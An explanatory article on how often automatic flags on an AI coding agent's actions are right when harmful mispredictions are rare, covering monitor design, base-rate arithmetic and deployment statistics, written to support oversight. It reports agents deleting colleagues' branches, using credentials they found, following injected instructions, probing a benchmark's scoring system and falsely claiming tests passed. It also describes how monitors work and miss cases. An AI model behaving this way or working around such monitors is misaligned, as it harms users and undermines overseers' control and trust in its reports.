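# How often a flag is right when an AI agent's harmful mispredictions are rare

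## What a flag on an agent's action is meant to catch

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task through a series of actions, such as running shell commands, fetching web pages, editing files and changing database records. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few are harmful and hard to undo, so developers add an automatic check before each action runs. A *flag* marks an action as suspect, and an *escalation* sends the flagged action to a person before it runs. People can review only so many actions, so it matters what share of flags are right. That share depends on the quality of the check and on how rare the mistakes are that it looks for.

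Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while remote ones sit on a server that the whole team uses. The agent lists the remote branches and deletes all those with old-looking names, thinking they are its own leftovers. Several belong to colleagues, and any work that existed only there is gone. This case combines two examples from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system of the company's coding agent. In one, an agent makes a sweeping deletion after a vague request to clean up, and in the other, an agent thinks a branch is its own when it isn't.

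Any agent that picks an action makes some prediction, stated or not, about what the action will do. A *harmful misprediction* is an action that would cause harm but that the agent, or a separate forecasting model, predicted would be harmless.

### Flagging forecast harm

The simplest checks flag a proposed action if it looks dangerous in the current situation. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks reactive and describes a case they miss. An agent setting up a Python environment for a project changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The code now runs, so the change looks like a repair. But the package manager and other services depended on the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the system.

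A *predictive guardrail* tries to catch this kind of action by forecasting what follows from it. SafePred, which Chen and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer through its interface, works in five steps. Here they are with the branch deletion put through them:

1. Before the task, a language model reads the operator's safety documents, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. The system adds a general rule against actions that lead away from the task's goal. One of the extracted rules might forbid deleting shared resources without approval.
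2. The agent proposes the deletion. A second language model serves as the *world model*, a model that predicts how an action will change its surroundings. It receives the current state, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and the most recent steps (at most seven in the experiments).
3. The world model writes two forecasts in ordinary language. The short-term one describes the immediate change: these branches disappear from the server. The long-term one describes the effect on the task, including whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can reverse. It does not simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such chains of predictions unreliable.
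4. The world model compares the forecasts with the rules and lists the rules that the action would break, with reasons. A fixed function turns the list into a risk score, r.
5. If r is at or below a preset threshold τ, the deletion runs. If r is above τ, the guardrail holds the action back and returns the reasons to the agent, which revises its plan and proposes something else. The new proposal goes through the same check, up to a maximum number of attempts.

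SafePred returns its flags to the agent, but the same score could trigger an escalation instead. Auto mode brings in a person after repeated denials. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer systems of this family, including SafeMCP, JANUS, and SeerGuard for phone apps. It distinguishes between using a forecast as advice that the agent may ignore and using it as a gate that every revised action must pass again. The paper's own test found that forecasts can miss many risky cases even when overall accuracy looks good.

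Step 3 is the weak point. If the world model also mistakes the branches for the agent's own, it forecasts a tidy repository, step 4 finds no broken rule, and the deletion runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are and how well they are calibrated, that is, how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Overly cautious forecasts interfere with ordinary work, and overly optimistic ones allow harmful actions.

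### Flagging doubt about the forecast

An *uncertainty signal* measures how unsure a model is of its output. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) lists four sources researchers use for this signal: the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, the agreement between several answers to the same question, the model's internal activity, and the confidence rating it generates when prompted. A high reading can trigger a search for more information, a request for help or clarification, or a handover to a stronger model.

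The right response to an agent's uncertainty depends on its source, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers. If the agent is unsure what "old" means, it should ask the programmer. If it doesn't know who owns a branch, it should look that up, and if the server returned a stale list, it should query again. If an early error has carried through several steps, it should go back and replan. A single uncertainty score does not distinguish these cases.

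Robotics offers the cleanest statement of how the two flags differ. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter that overrides a robot's actions, with one condition for each kind of trouble. Let z be the state that the world model forecasts, and let ℓ(z) be a learned safety margin that falls below zero when z is a failure, such as a toppled tower of blocks. Let u be the disagreement among several predictors about the next state. Then:

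- a forecast failure is a case where ℓ(z) < 0;
- an unreliable forecast is a case where u > ε, with ε a threshold set from data on familiar situations.

The filter treats either condition as a failure that the agent should avoid. In the branch example, the first condition is met when the agent predicts that colleagues will lose work, and the second when it can't determine whose branches they are. Neither is met when the agent is wrongly sure that the branches are its own.

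Confident errors of this sort are well documented, though mostly not in agents with shell access. In one simulation by Seo and colleagues, a car drives into a region missing from the world model's training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot. Their disagreement measure is meant to catch such cases, but they note that a forecast can still be wrong when the situation looks familiar. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks. Long forecasts could drift toward familiar situations, and the disagreement among predictors then shrank even as the forecast moved away from what the simulator did. They present the drift itself as an observation, since it rests on reading plots.

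Language models show the same pattern in question answering. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled fifteen extra answers to each question and picked out the errors that the model repeated every time. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that measures how much the meaning varies between answers scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that repeated (Llama 3.1 8B, science questions). Larger models made fewer varying errors but no fewer repeated ones.

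Letting the model reason first may make agreement even weaker evidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and measured how often two wrong answers to a question matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons; for the smaller model on one mathematics set, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the overall harm to majority voting was small. Neither of these two studies tested repeated questions to an agent about who owns a branch, but there is no obvious reason why a settled false belief about ownership would produce more varied answers than one about chemistry.

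A second model can help detect errors that the first keeps repeating. Llama 3.1 70B kept repeating an error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did, and Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a second model's internal activity to the detector. This is a reason to run the agent and its world model on different underlying models. Zhao and colleagues used the same model for both by default in their experiments.

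Asking the agent how confident it is does not solve the problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded on 22 percent of tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same overconfidence with three methods of asking, and suggests it arises because agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. The scores can still be used to rank actions from more to less doubtful, but they need correction before they can be used as probabilities.

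Uncertainty flags also fire on harmless actions. For example, an agent might call an in-house script that only prints branch names, when no script like it appeared in the model's training data. The forecast is unreliable, so u exceeds the threshold and a reviewer has to check a harmless listing. Seo and colleagues tested uncertainty flags in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls a block from a stack. With a filter that used only predicted failures, 30 percent of runs failed, 1 percent ran out of time, and the filter intervened 7.2 percent of the time. Adding their uncertainty condition cut failures to 20 percent, but the filter then intervened 37.7 percent of the time and 8 percent of runs ran out of time. A cruder measure, which counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty, intervened 50.9 percent of the time and left 28 percent of runs unfinished. Some of the extra interventions were useful,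 since failures fell, but the figures do not show how many were needless.

### Harmful actions that are not mispredictions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and only one of them is by definition a mistake about consequences.

- *Overeager behaviour.* The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Its forecast may be quite accurate. It expects the credential to work, and it works.
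- *Honest mistakes.* The agent misjudges how far the action reaches. It thinks a resource is for testing only when others share it, or takes a colleague's branch for its own.
- *Injected instructions.* Text planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirects the agent toward an attacker's aim.
- *Misalignment.* The agent pursues a goal of its own and may foresee the harm exactly. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

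"Harmful misprediction" mainly covers honest mistakes. The other three can involve a misprediction too, if the agent or the world model expected no harm. It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent mispredicted. For example, Anthropic attributes the branch deletion in its incident log to overeagerness, which fits if the agent knew the branches were shared and assumed the user wanted them gone, but if the agent thought the branches were its own, it mispredicted. The command is the same in both cases, and auto mode's classifier could not reliably distinguish them because Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the tools' outputs before the classifier runs, partly so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action.

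Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to stop the action, but the cause does matter for measurement. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate for real overeager actions comes from 52 cases, and its other set of dangerous actions consists of synthetic attempts to send data out. Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on injected instructions and on a broad category of model misbehaviour. Most published detector figures likewise cover a wider class of actions, so they are only a proxy for performance on harmful mispredictions. They could overstate or understate that performance. An upload of secrets to an unknown address looks odd, while a mistaken deletion looks like any other deletion, which would make the published figures too flattering. But a detector that looks up who last worked on a branch might catch a mistaken branch deletion at once.

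### The four outcomes of a check

Once a detector has ruled on an action, there are four possibilities:

| | Harmful misprediction | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | Right flag | False flag |
| **Detector lets it pass** | Miss | Correct pass |

A flag is right if it stops the agent from deleting its colleagues' branches, and false if it stops the agent from deleting a branch that really is its own. The table leaves out harm that the agent foresaw. A reviewer would welcome a flag on those cases too, and when a detector is tested on the wider class that includes them, they are counted in the left-hand column of its table.

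Four quantities follow from the counts in the cells:

- The **base rate**, written p, is the share of all checked actions that are harmful mispredictions: right flags plus misses, divided by everything in the table. "Checked" matters here. Auto mode lets file reads and edits inside the project through without running its classifier, so those actions do not count.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful mispredictions that the detector flags: right flags divided by right flags plus misses. Other names are recall and true-positive rate. Anthropic reports the complement, the false-negative rate, which is the share missed.
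- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless actions that the detector flags: false flags divided by false flags plus correct passes.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: right flags divided by all flags. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.

In a hypothetical test set where harm is common, 20 of 100 actions are harmful mispredictions and the other 80 are harmless. A detector flags 16 of the harmful actions and 8 of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 80 percent, its false-positive rate is 10 percent, and its precision is 16 out of 24, or two thirds. Adding more harmless actions of the same kind would not change sensitivity, which is calculated only from harmful actions, or the false-positive rate, since the detector would flag the same share of harmless actions. Precision would fall because more of the flagged actions would be harmless.

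## Calculating precision from the base rate

In the test set of 100 actions, one action in five was a harmful misprediction and two flags in three were right. An agent that made harmful mispredictions that often would soon be taken out of use. Real rates are hard to measure, so this section uses two round figures, one harmful misprediction in a thousand checked actions and one in a million. It assumes a fairly good detector, with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate.

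### Counting a million actions

If one action in a thousand is a harmful misprediction, a million actions include 1,000 harmful mispredictions and 999,000 harmless actions. The detector flags 90 percent of the harmful mispredictions and 1 percent of the harmless actions, so 900 of its flags are correct and 9,990 are false.

| | Harmful misprediction | Harmless action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
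| **Detector lets it pass** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are right, so precision is 8.3 percent, or about one flag in twelve. Precision is this low even though the detector makes the correct call on 90 percent of harmful actions and 99 percent of harmless ones. There are 999 harmless actions for each harmful one, so wrongly flagging 1 percent of the harmless actions produces 9,990 false flags, compared with 900 correct ones.

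At a base rate of one in a million, ten million actions contain ten harmful mispredictions on average. The detector flags nine of them, along with about 100,000 harmless actions, so about one flag in 11,000 is right.

### The formula

The same steps work for any number of actions, N. Of these, N × p are harmful mispredictions, and the detector flags a share s of them (s is its sensitivity). The other N × (1 − p) are harmless, and the detector flags a share f of them (f is its false-positive rate). Dividing the right flags by all flags cancels N:

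precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Bayes' rule gives the same result. It relates the probability of harm given a flag to the probability of a flag given harm:

P(harm | flag) = P(flag | harm) × P(harm) / P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given". On the right, P(flag | harm) is s and P(harm) is p. An action is both harmful and flagged with probability s × p, and both harmless and flagged with probability f × (1 − p), so P(flag) is the sum of the two. Substituting these gives the formula above.

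Researchers who test monitors for AI agents have begun to report this calculation. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict from an agent's early steps that the agent will end up acting unethically. It calculates the precision of a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false-positive rate. At a base rate of 8 percent, 44 percent of the detector's flags are right. The 8 percent is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper uses as the closest available stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by agents themselves.

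In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) calculated precision from the base rate for monitors of coding agents. Their best monitor, a language model that judges each proposed step, caught 95.4 percent of the runs in which an agent departed harmfully from its task and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the clean runs. Harmful runs made up 8.1 percent of their larger test collection, and at that rate they calculated a precision of 60 percent.

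Precision drops quickly at lower base rates. Here it is for a detector with 90 percent sensitivity:

| Base rate | False-positive rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0018% | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Precision is nearly the same along each diagonal of the table. A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate has a precision of 48 percent at a base rate of one in a hundred. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall tenfold to keep precision about the same. In the last row, harm is a thousand times rarer than in the row above, and even a detector that flags only one harmless action in 10,000 is wrong on 111 out of 112 flags.

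A published "false alarm rate" can be used as f only if it means the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found several incompatible definitions of the term in research on detecting network attacks. Some researchers used it this way, but others meant the share of alarms that are false, or the share of attacks that the detector missed. At a base rate of one in a thousand and 90 percent sensitivity, a "1 percent false alarm rate" means a precision of 8.3 percent if it is f, and 99 percent if it is the share of alarms that are false.

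### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Half of the flags are right when right flags and false flags are equally common, that is, when s × p = f × (1 − p). Solving for f gives the break-even false-positive rate:

f = s × p / (1 − p)

For at least half of a detector's flags to be right, its false-positive rate can be no higher than sp / (1 − p), where s is the sensitivity and p is the base rate. With 90 percent sensitivity and a base rate of one in a thousand, this limit is 0.0009 / 0.999, or about 0.09 percent, which is one false flag per 1,100 or so harmless actions. At a base rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.9 false flags per million harmless actions. When harm is rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and can be ignored, so at this sensitivity the false-positive rate has to be slightly lower than the base rate.

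Better sensitivity does little for precision. Suppose the example detector caught every harmful misprediction, with false positives still at 1 percent. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a million actions would give 1,000 right flags and the same 9,990 false ones, raising precision from 8.3 to 9.1 percent. At one in a million, precision would rise from one right flag in about 11,100 to one in about 10,000. Sensitivity was already 90 percent, so it could grow by only a ninth, and precision can't grow by a larger proportion than sensitivity does.

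If the developer keeps sensitivity the same and cuts the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, precision at a base rate of one in a thousand rises from 8.3 to 47 percent, nearly a sixfold gain. At a base rate of one in a million, it rises from one in 11,100 to one in 1,110, almost exactly tenfold. The gain is smaller at the higher base rate because correct flags already make up a noticeable share of all flags there, and their number doesn't fall when false flags are cut.

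These two improvements are usually not independent. Most detectors score each action and flag those above a threshold, and a stricter threshold removes correct flags along with false ones. If the tenfold cut in false positives also lowered sensitivity from 90 to 60 percent, precision at a base rate of one in a thousand would be 600 out of 1,599, or 38 percent. That is more than four times the original precision, but the detector would miss 400 harmful mispredictions in a million actions instead of 100.

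*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious shell commands, a task close to checking an agent's commands. The detector produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, and they later traced this to the base rate. They advised against tightening the models much further because they preferred having analysts sift through false alarms to missing real attacks. Whether that is sensible for agents depends on how much work the reviews take and how much harm the misses cause.

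### What a flag does to the odds of harm

A flag that is wrong eleven times out of twelve still carries a lot of information. It raises the chance that an action was a harmful misprediction from one in a thousand to one in twelve.

The change is easiest to follow in odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't. A probability of one in a thousand is odds of 1 to 999. To get the odds after a flag, apply Bayes' rule to harm and again to harmlessness, then divide:

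P(harm | flag) / P(harmless | flag) = (s × p) / (f × (1 − p))

P(flag) was in both denominators and has cancelled. What remains splits into two factors, s / f and p / (1 − p). The second is the odds before the flag, so:

odds after a flag = likelihood ratio × odds before

The *likelihood ratio*, s / f, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harmful action than a harmless one. For the example detector it is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11, which again gives 8.3 percent. If one in a million is harmful, the same 90-fold increase starts from much lower odds, 1:999,999, and raises them to 90:999,999, or about 1:11,100.

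This makes it easy to calculate a detector's precision at another base rate, provided its two error rates stay the same. The best monitor tested by Felicia and colleagues has a likelihood ratio of 0.954 / 0.056, or about 17. Its precision is about 60 percent when 8.1 percent of runs are harmful, but would be about 1.7 percent if only one run in a thousand were. They also tested a set of 847 text-matching rules, which caught 86 percent of harmful runs but flagged 78 percent of clean ones, for a likelihood ratio of 1.1. At the 8.1 percent base rate, a flag from these rules raises the probability of harm to only 8.9 percent.

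The odds form can also be run backwards, from a desired precision to the likelihood ratio it requires. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, does this for the tools that US courts use to predict violent offences by defendants awaiting trial. To reach a precision of α, a flag needs

likelihood ratio ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − p) / p

For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against harm, which are 99 to 1 at a base rate of one in a hundred, 999 to 1 at one in a thousand and 999,999 to 1 at one in a million. For nine in ten flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must be nine times higher. Pollanen estimates that the court tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6.

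Pollanen also proves that correcting a poorly calibrated detector's scores does not raise the likelihood ratio. If the correction keeps the cases in the same order, each threshold on the old scale has a matching threshold on the new one with the same cases above it. After such a correction, a detector built on an agent's confidence ratings would flag the same actions at the matching threshold and have the same precision.

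Measuring how much uncertainty a detector removes also shows that an unreliable flag can be informative. *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability* proposes a score for this. It takes the entropy of the events, a standard measure of uncertainty about which are attacks, and calculates the share that the alarms remove. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the example detector scores about 48 percent, even though 92 percent of its flags are false. At one in a million, it scores about 26 percent.

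An action that the detector lets pass becomes less suspect. In the table of a million actions, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged ones are harmful mispredictions, so the remaining risk is about one in 9,900. At a base rate of one in a million, it is about one in 9.9 million. The general formula is

remaining risk = (1 − s) × p / ((1 − s) × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

A pass multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by (1 − s) / (1 − f), which for the example detector is 0.1 / 0.99, or about a tenth. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a flagged action is therefore more than 800 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. If one in a million is harmful, it is nearly 900 times as likely.

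The remaining risk is small mostly because the base rate is low. At a base rate of one in a thousand, 99.9 percent of actions would be harmless without a detector. Among the actions the detector lets pass, that share rises to 99.99 percent. The detector still misses one harmful misprediction in ten, however rare they are.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security decades before it did with AI agents. An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a computer's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful these systems can be. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging how likely it is. Axelsson illustrated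 it with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1 percent of those who test positive are sick.

His figures describe an imagined site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users:

- The computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. An audit record is a log entry for something that a user or program did.
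- The site suffers one or two attempted intrusions a day. The calculation uses two.
- Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. He estimated this from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions left in the logs of one operating system.

Twenty records in a million therefore belong to an intrusion, and p is 2 in 100,000. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000. If the system detects every intrusion, the formula gives a precision of two thirds. If it detects 70 percent, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision is 58 percent. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 percent even with perfect detection. From these assumptions, he concluded that detectors needed a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000.

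In 1999, Axelsson doubted that even detectors designed to find specified kinds of forbidden behaviour could meet this standard while still catching half or more of the attacks. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the standard with published test results and is less definite. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, which means that between about one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be right. But a few came close to the standard, including the best performer in a large evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

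That evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson pointed out that its value depended on how closely the simulation resembled real traffic. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh critiqued the same evaluation and its successor, questioning some of the methods and noting that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their data.

The number of intrusions is the weakest assumption. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and said that real figures were hard to get. Precision is also sensitive to the number of intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, one intrusion a day instead of two lowers precision from 67 to 50 percent, and one a month lowers it to about 3 percent. An error in the assumed detection rate matters much less, as the small gap between 67 and 58 percent shows.

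The requirement that half the alarms be right was also a judgement. No experiment had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who operate power stations, paper mills and ships. He thought most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also treated all intrusions as one kind, equally easy to detect, and acknowledged that this was a simplification. Someone using a stolen password, for instance, might leave traces in far more than ten records.

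### Records, events and tasks

The required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson calculated the base rate from single records but counted alarms by "event", a bundle of ten records. A million records a day make 100,000 events, so the required rate allows one false alarm a day against two intrusions. The base rate is the same either way (20 in 1,000,000 records or 2 in 100,000 events) because he assumed that each intrusion fills exactly one event.

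The choice matters when the detector classifies each record separately. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per record, a million records a day produce ten false alarms. Perfect detection adds 20 correct alarms, one for each record that an intrusion touched, so the formula still gives a precision of two thirds. But those 20 alarms come from only two intrusions. If the security officer groups them by incident and the false alarms are scattered, the officer has twelve cases to investigate, and two of them, or 17 percent, are real. Raising that to two thirds would require a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per record. The 17 percent and the required rate would be the same if each intrusion left a trace in only one record.

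Axelsson admitted that he had somewhat skirted this issue, but his paper's conclusion suggests avoiding it by comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. One false alarm a day against two intrusions means the same whether the logs contain a million small records or a thousand large ones.

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms when it is applied to small, numerous units. Erbacher took a rate of 0.37 percent, close to the best he found reported, and applied it to network packets, the small pieces into which computers divide the data they send. An organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets an hour, which would produce roughly 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alarms an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift. Erbacher noted that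 counting whole sessions instead of packets makes the problem less severe.

Later work on measuring detectors repeatedly met the same difficulty. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that any comparison of detectors must be careful about the unit, since one detector may count packets and another whole traffic flows. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* names the base-rate fallacy and the unit of analysis as two key obstacles.

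For AI agents, the unit is usually either the action or the task, and mixing the two gives badly wrong answers. Suppose every task has ten actions, one action in a thousand is a harmful misprediction, and no task contains more than one. Then one task in a hundred contains one. If a designer puts that 1 percent into the formula with the example detector's false-positive rate of 1 percent per action, the result is a precision of 48 percent, but only 8.3 percent of flagged actions are harmful. The false-positive rate per task is also higher than 1 percent, because the detector has ten chances per task to raise a false flag.

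How much higher the rate is for whole tasks has to be measured. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that tries to catch an agent as it is about to leak information, with the threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless calls to the model. The monitor raised at least one flag in 59 percent of tasks. That share would have been about 69 percent if flags were independent, but they tended to cluster in the same tasks. The 5 percent describes the workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but the 59 percent is the relevant figure if a flag stops the agent altogether. In that case, the paper recommends setting a stricter threshold based on whole tasks.

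## How rare harmful mispredictions are

The earlier rates of one in a thousand and one in a million were round figures. To measure the base rate, a team has to decide what event to count, how severe it must be, which actions to include in the total, and whether the unit is the action or the task. Published figures on AI agents differ on all four points, and none of those below is strictly a rate of harmful mispredictions.

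### One deployment, several base rates

If a company's coding agent completes 10,000 tasks in a month and takes 60 actions in each, it takes 600,000 actions in all. Sixty actions per task is realistic. *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, has about 59 tool calls per session (355,000 calls in 6,000 sessions), and each tool call is one action.

The company later reviews everything the agent did and finds 600 harmful mispredictions. They fall in only 400 tasks, because an agent that is wrong about who owns one branch tends to delete several. In 30 of those tasks, one misprediction did irreversible harm.

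| | Per action | Per task |
|---|---|---|
| **Any harm** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 |
| **Irreversible harm** | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 333 |

All four base rates are correct for the same month, and the highest is 800 times the lowest. Which flags count as right depends on the severity chosen. The example detector (90 percent sensitivity, 1 percent false positives) would raise about 6,500 flags on these actions. Of those, 540 (8.3 percent) would be right if any harm counts, but only 27 (0.4 percent) would be right if the harm must be irreversible.

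The rate of harmful mispredictions has to be measured over the actions that the detector checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a second agent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, a closed-off area where the coding agent can work freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewing agent denied 7 of the other 720. Those 7 denials are 0.07 percent of all actions and about 1 percent of the reviewed ones.

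Logs can also leave out part of the population. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a pilot assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed every call by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of its work. If subagents make different mistakes from main agents, a rate calculated from such logs will be off by an unknown amount.

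The rate of harmful mispredictions in a benchmark depends on which scenarios its designers choose. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) ran Claude Code on the same scenarios with and without a declaration of what the user had consented to. The agent went beyond its task in 0.0 percent of runs with the declaration and 17.1 percent without it. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on server infrastructure, reports 27 risky actions in the logs of 515 trials. Nineteen were attempts to probe the test's scoring system during a single database-recovery task, and only three were destructive file operations. The paper states that these counts are not a calibrated risk rate.

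### What deployments have published

Developers' complaints provide the closest thing to a count of harm in real use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence and left 16,118 episodes. In about nine in ten of these, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. The agent damaged the system in 1,372 episodes, and in 11 of those the damage was hard to reverse, as when an agent rewrote a repository's history and deleted uncommitted work.

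That comes to one episode of damage per 15 sessions and one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,870 sessions. At 59 actions per session, the rates would be about one in 900 actions and one in 110,000. This conversion is rough because most of the sessions took place in code editors, where developers sent fewer messages than in the command-line sessions that *SWE-chat* collects. So 59 is probably too high, and the true rates per action are probably higher.

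The count of 11 is uncertain. The model's severity labels matched the experts' labels only 64 percent of the time, and mislabelling one episode in a thousand would add or hide about 16 cases. Even with perfect labels, a count of 11 could plausibly arise by chance if the expected number were between about 5 and 20.

These episodes also differ from harmful mispredictions in kind. Three quarters of the damage was to code or to the state of the task, such as a broken build. An agent usually causes such damage through file edits, which auto mode doesn't check when they are inside the project. In 38 percent of episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and it may have foreseen the result exactly. The count also omits harm that the developer fixed without comment or never noticed.

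Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a rate per action. The company's model, Claude, classified 998,481 tool calls from customers' software and judged 0.8 percent of them irreversible. An irreversible action can be harmless. The study's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the business wants. If the labels are right, at most 0.8 percent of these calls caused irreversible harm. The study can't give a rate per task because Anthropic had no reliable way to group the calls into sessions. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations.

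The seven denials at OpenAI give a ceiling of another sort. A denial is a flag, so the seven may include false flags, and the reviewing agent may have missed other cases. But flags on harmful actions cannot outnumber all flags, which means that

p ≤ share of actions flagged / s

Trębacz and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 90.3 percent on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. If the reviewing agent had the same sensitivity on real cases, at most about 1.1 percent of the reviewed actions in the snapshot were harmful, and possibly none were. Any team can calculate this limit from its flag rate and a reasonable estimate of its detector's sensitivity, without labelling any actions. The limit does not cover the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

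A severity threshold can exclude harmful mispredictions from a count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 percent of *SWE-chat* sessions, for instance by claiming that tests had passed when nobody had run them. A case counted as severe if its consequences were serious or the agent's conduct was flagrant. But the model that judged the sessions was instructed not to mark a case as severe if the agent seemed to believe its own claim and had some basis for doing so. The 1.8 percent would therefore exclude a harmful misprediction by an agent that honestly misread a test log and shipped broken code.

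Incident collections sort cases by cause but don't record how many actions went well. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 reported incidents, 67 of them with coding agents. In 25 of the 199, or about one in eight, the agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount, which is close to what "harmful misprediction" means. Calculating a base rate would also require the number of actions agents took over the same period and the number of incidents that went unreported.

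One in a thousand and one in a million are therefore still assumptions. The rough conversion from developers' complaints puts damage of any kind near one in a thousand and hard-to-reverse damage between the two rates. This makes both rates reasonable to calculate with, but it doesn't confirm either.

### Harm among sessions already flagged

The published figures that look most like base rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand,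 6.3 percent contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions.

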